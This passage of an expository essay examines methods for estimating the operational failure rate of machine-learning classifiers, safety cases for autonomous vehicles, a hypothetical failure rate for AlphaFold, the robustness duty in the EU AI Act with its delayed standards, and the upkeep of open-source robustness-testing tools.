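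Their main example comes from a Siemens Mobility challenge. The inputs are points in a 1 × 1 square, each belonging to one of two classes. The closest pair of points with different labels was 0.004013 apart, so Zhao and colleagues divided the square into 250 × 250 cells, each 0.004 wide. They estimated the operational profile by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump at each data point and averages the bumps. To estimate the error rates, they drew points uniformly at random from each cell (the Monte Carlo method).

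A cell that contains data gets its label from that data. If the data in a cell have different labels, the program cautiously sets the cell's error rate to 1. For a cell with no data, the program uses the model to classify random points from the cell and treats the majority label as correct. This assumes that the model does better than random guessing in every cell.

This vote hides the worst errors. If the model labels every point in an empty cell green when the correct label is red, the vote comes out green and the estimated error rate is 0% instead of 100%. With two classes, the estimate for an empty cell cannot exceed 50%. Zhao and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest finding such regions and paying people to label them.

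The minimum distance can also shrink as more data are collected, because it is calculated only from the data available so far. If two classes actually touch, further sampling will keep producing closer pairs. In two artificial datasets that Zhao and colleagues made, the distance was 0.0044 where the data were sparse and 0.0020 where they were dense. They recommend monitoring the distance and redrawing the cells when it changes, but if it kept shrinking, no cell size would be safe near the boundary.

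### What the case studies found

The table gives the results for the three sets of points. The last column shows the upper bound calculated from the printed variances.

| Dataset | Error on test points | Unweighted average over cells | Estimated failure rate | Upper bound as printed | Upper bound by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | 0.49% | about 0.9% |
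| Artificial, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | 0.83% | about 1.6% |
| Artificial, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 0.53% | about 0.8% |

The printed bounds are too low because they add 1.96 times the variance instead of 1.96 times its square root. In the Siemens example, the weighted failure rate is higher than the unweighted average because the errors cluster near the boundary between the classes, where the data are also densest.

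The error on test points, in the first column, is a bigger concern. The method assumes that the dataset is a random sample of the inputs in use. If so, the test error estimates the same failure rate without any cells. Yet it is almost four times the method's estimate for the Siemens data and almost ten times for the sparse data, where the test error is 8% and even the corrected bound is only 1.6%. The self-labelled empty cells seem a likelier reason for the low average over cells than the robustness Zhao and colleagues infer from it, since the gap is smallest for the dense data. Smoothing may also contribute. In the Siemens example the bumps were 0.2 wide, or 50 cells, which moves some of the weight away from the crowded boundary. Smoothing also makes errors in neighbouring weights rise and fall together, so the variance is probably too low.

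### Where images defeat the method

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of input values. Dividing the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image into ten intervals gives $10^{3072}$ cells, nearly all of them empty. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They estimated the profile in this compressed space, using 8 numbers for each MNIST image and 16 for each CIFAR-10 image, and tested robustness on the pixels.

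Even then, they could test only the cells with the most weight, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. That takes about 20 hours for MNIST, at 0.43 seconds per cell, and 43 hours for CIFAR-10, at 6.74 seconds per cell. The estimated failure rates were 3.7% for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, against test errors of 2.4% and 8.5%. The method was meant to give an upper bound on the failure rate, but there is none here because neither estimate has a variance.

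Many of the same researchers extended the approach in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021). They tested a random sample of images instead of the most common cells, which let them calculate a variance. Around each CIFAR-10 image, they allowed noise of up to 0.1 per pixel value, about three times the usual 8/255, and assumed that every change within that limit was equally likely. Ordinary photographs don't vary like this, so the resulting failure rate predicts failures in use only if the real camera produces similarly heavy, uniform noise.

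The weights in the extended version also look wrong. Dong and colleagues draw images at random from a dataset that they assume follows the operational profile, then weight each image by how common its kind is. Common kinds already appear more often in such a sample, so weighting them counts their frequency twice. Suppose 90% of inputs have an error rate of 1% and the other 10% have an error rate of 20%. The true failure rate is 2.9%, but weighting the sampled images by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 1.2%. The weights would make sense only if the sample had equal numbers of each kind, as in a deliberately balanced dataset.

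For images, labelling a random sample of real inputs from use is simpler and safer than the cell method. It needs no cells, no minimum distance and no vote by the model, but every input needs a label, and showing that failures are rare takes tens of thousands of inputs. The cell method is more attractive when inputs have only a few dimensions. Its separate error rates and adjustable weights also work with broad conditions such as rain and snow in place of cells, if the tester labels real examples of each.

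### From a classifier to a whole system

A misclassification causes harm only if a system acts on it. Dong and colleagues therefore make the failure rate part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. UK law requires the nuclear industry to produce safety cases.

The main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment. Experts begin with a hazard study, in which they apply guide words such as "no value", "wrong value" and "too late" to each flow of data in the vehicle and ask what could follow. For instance, if the object detector passes a wrong value to the path planner, the vehicle may steer erratically and come too close to a pipe. They then arrange these chains of events in a fault tree, which shows which combinations of failures lead to an accident.

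A fault tree turns a target for the whole vehicle into a target for the classifier. Suppose a collision requires the classifier to miss a pipe and the sonar to fail at the same time. If the sonar fails in 1 of 100 encounters and the operator tolerates one collision in 100,000 encounters, the classifier may miss up to 1 pipe in 1,000. This assumes that the two fail independently. If a cloud of bubbles can make both fail, the classifier has to miss fewer than 1 pipe in 1,000.

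Somebody still has to decide what failure rate is tolerable. Dong and colleagues describe rules for comparing a new system with an old one, such as the French requirement that new railway technology be at least as safe as comparable existing systems. They suggest comparing the underwater vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but they found too few records of how often people fail at the task.

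Dong and colleagues also tried the method on a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs, comparing a normally trained detector with one trained on adversarial examples. Adversarial training lowered the average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds objects, from 0.99 to 0.80, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. From the estimated failure rates, they conclude that adversarial training can harm reliability when it lowers ordinary accuracy this much. The underwater detector's average precision fell less, from 0.92 to 0.85, and its estimated failure rate improved. Making a detector more robust therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be more reliable, even when the method for estimating reliability gives robustness a lot of weight.

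The argument covers only classification. Dong and colleagues leave out whether the detector locates an object correctly, reacts in time and keeps track of it, though a failure in any of these could also cause a collision.

### What a failure rate for protein structures would need

Zhao and colleagues designed their method for classifiers. Extending it to AlphaFold is a thought experiment, not an existing result, but it shows which evidence is missing. If $A(S)$ is the predicted structure for sequence $S$, $T(S)$ the true one, $d$ a measure of structural error and $t$ the largest error a user can accept, the failure rate would be

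$$\lambda = \Pr_S\left[d(A(S), T(S)) > t\right],$$

with $S$ drawn from the sequences that users submit.

The tolerance $t$ has to suit the use. A chemist fitting a drug into a pocket may need the surrounding atoms to be within 1 or 2 Å of their true positions, whereas a biologist identifying a protein's family may need only a TM-score of 0.5. An error in the hinge angle between two domains could make a prediction useless to someone studying how the domains fit together, but make no difference to the chemist. One program would thus have several failure rates on the same proteins, depending on the use.

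The profile matters at least as much. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with crystal structures, and their results allow a rough calculation that uses AlphaFold's confidence bands in place of cells. Multiplying the fraction of residues more than 2 Å off in each band by the band's share of their sample, then adding the results, gives a failure rate of 13% per residue.

Now suppose that the share of residues with a pLDDT above 90 falls from 86% to 36%, its level in AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins, and that the other bands contain 15%, 10% and 39% of residues. The same error rates then give a failure rate of 40%. This figure is only an illustration, because many low-confidence residues belong to flexible stretches that have no single true position. "More than 2 Å off" has no clear meaning for them, so a usable definition of failure would have to exclude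 them or count low confidence as the correct answer.

Public archives of structures can't supply the profile because they contain proteins that researchers chose to study and were able to measure, while users also submit mutants and newly designed sequences. Companies that run prediction servers could build a profile from their logs, if their users agreed. They would need to update the profile regularly, since a single design program can submit more sequences in a day than a laboratory studies in a year.

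Minimum class separation fails for proteins, because replacing one amino acid can switch the fold. So a known structure doesn't determine the correct answer for every nearby sequence, even if it does for most. Letting the model label the empty cells would be even worse. AlphaFold 3 tends to keep predicting the original fold even when the sequence is heavily mutated, so its wrong predictions would become the labels in exactly the cells where it fails.

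The remaining option is to measure true structures for a random sample of submitted sequences. Estimating a failure rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 structures, which is expensive but not unreasonable. The harder problem is that laboratories won't be able to solve the structures of some proteins. If they try 400, solve 280 and find 28 bad predictions, the failure rate is 10% among the solved proteins but could be anywhere from 7% to 37% across all 400. The unsolved proteins are probably not typical, since unstable mutants are hard to measure and to predict.

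### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU adopted its AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust. Examples of high-risk uses on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assists in robotic surgery.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a critique of this duty, summarises what Article 15 requires. Providers must ensure an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Systems that keep learning after release need safeguards against biased outputs feeding back into their training. Article 15 contains no metrics or thresholds, and leaves the Commission and others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods later.

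Tamponi and colleagues object that a provider can't tell from this what to demonstrate. They argue that any robustness claim has to state which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand, and that both depend on the use, the data and the model. They compare two studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. One tested a network for kidney cancer with six kinds of adversarial attack. The other trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both studies report robustness, but neither shows whether its network would withstand the kind of change tested in the other.

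Existing technical standards do little to resolve this. ISO/IEC 24029-1, the only international robustness standard that the EU had adopted when Tamponi and colleagues wrote, gives an overview of test methods for neural networks. They report that it describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no network can do. A second part covers formal proofs, and a planned third part is to cover attacks and distribution shift. The series does not cover AI systems that aren't neural networks.

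They propose general standards with shared terms, more detailed ones for each field, and a public collection of recommended tests that providers can help update. The diagnosis is convincing, though the law has to be somewhat vague, because a single maximum failure rate for exam scoring and surgery would make no sense. In the traffic-sign example, even one system's failure rate changes with the season. A general standard could still require every provider to state the operational profile, the changes tested, the definition of failure and the uncertainty of the result. Detailed standards for each field would also take years, and the general ones are already late.

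### Rules and standards in December 2026

The duty does not yet apply. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because the standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

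Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only gained time. Raposo objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, whereas Tamponi and colleagues want more detailed guidance. Postponement addresses neither concern, because it doesn't change what Article 15 requires or explain how to test for it.

Harmonised standards are supposed to provide the explanation. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the matching legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity"). In 2023, the Commission ordered the standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that a small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end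 of 2026. As of 21 October 2026, the European Parliament listed only one published harmonised standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

Work on the robustness standard seems to have returned to an earlier stage. It began as half of a draft on "Accuracy and robustness", which still appears in the *AI trustworthiness framework* listing from DIN, the German standards body. DIN now also lists a separate robustness project, which began on 4 August 2026 and has no draft attached. Accuracy became its own project on the same day. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission still has to check it against the law before the standard gives a presumption of conformity. A provider preparing for December 2027 may therefore have little time to work with the finished text.

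Outsiders also find it hard to follow the drafting. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Finished standards are under copyright and so aren't freely available. Tamponi and colleagues note that, for this reason, researchers often use other definitions of robustness.

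### Whether the testing tools will last

Article 15 covers a system's whole life, so providers will have to repeat their robustness tests as models and conditions change. Many tests rely on free software that researchers wrote for a particular project. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 such tools on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and maintain code. It counted a tool as active if anyone had changed its main code in the previous 180 days. On 21 January 2026, five tools were active, 22 were inactive, and the owner of one had closed it to changes.

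They also estimated how long tools stay active, using a method that accounts for those that haven't yet become inactive. About 92% were still active after one year and 30% after five, and the median was 3.4 years. CleverHans, a well-known library of attacks, had no recent changes despite having more than 6,400 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

The 22 inactive tools may still work, as Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge, and a finished program doesn't need a change every six months. But the software these tools depend on keeps changing, and so do the attacks. A tool that still runs but uses attacks from several years ago is more dangerous than one that no longer runs, because it can overstate robustness without any warning. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording each tool's exact version, its maintenance status and the software it ran on, so that someone checking a robustness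 claim later can repeat the test and see how old its methods were.
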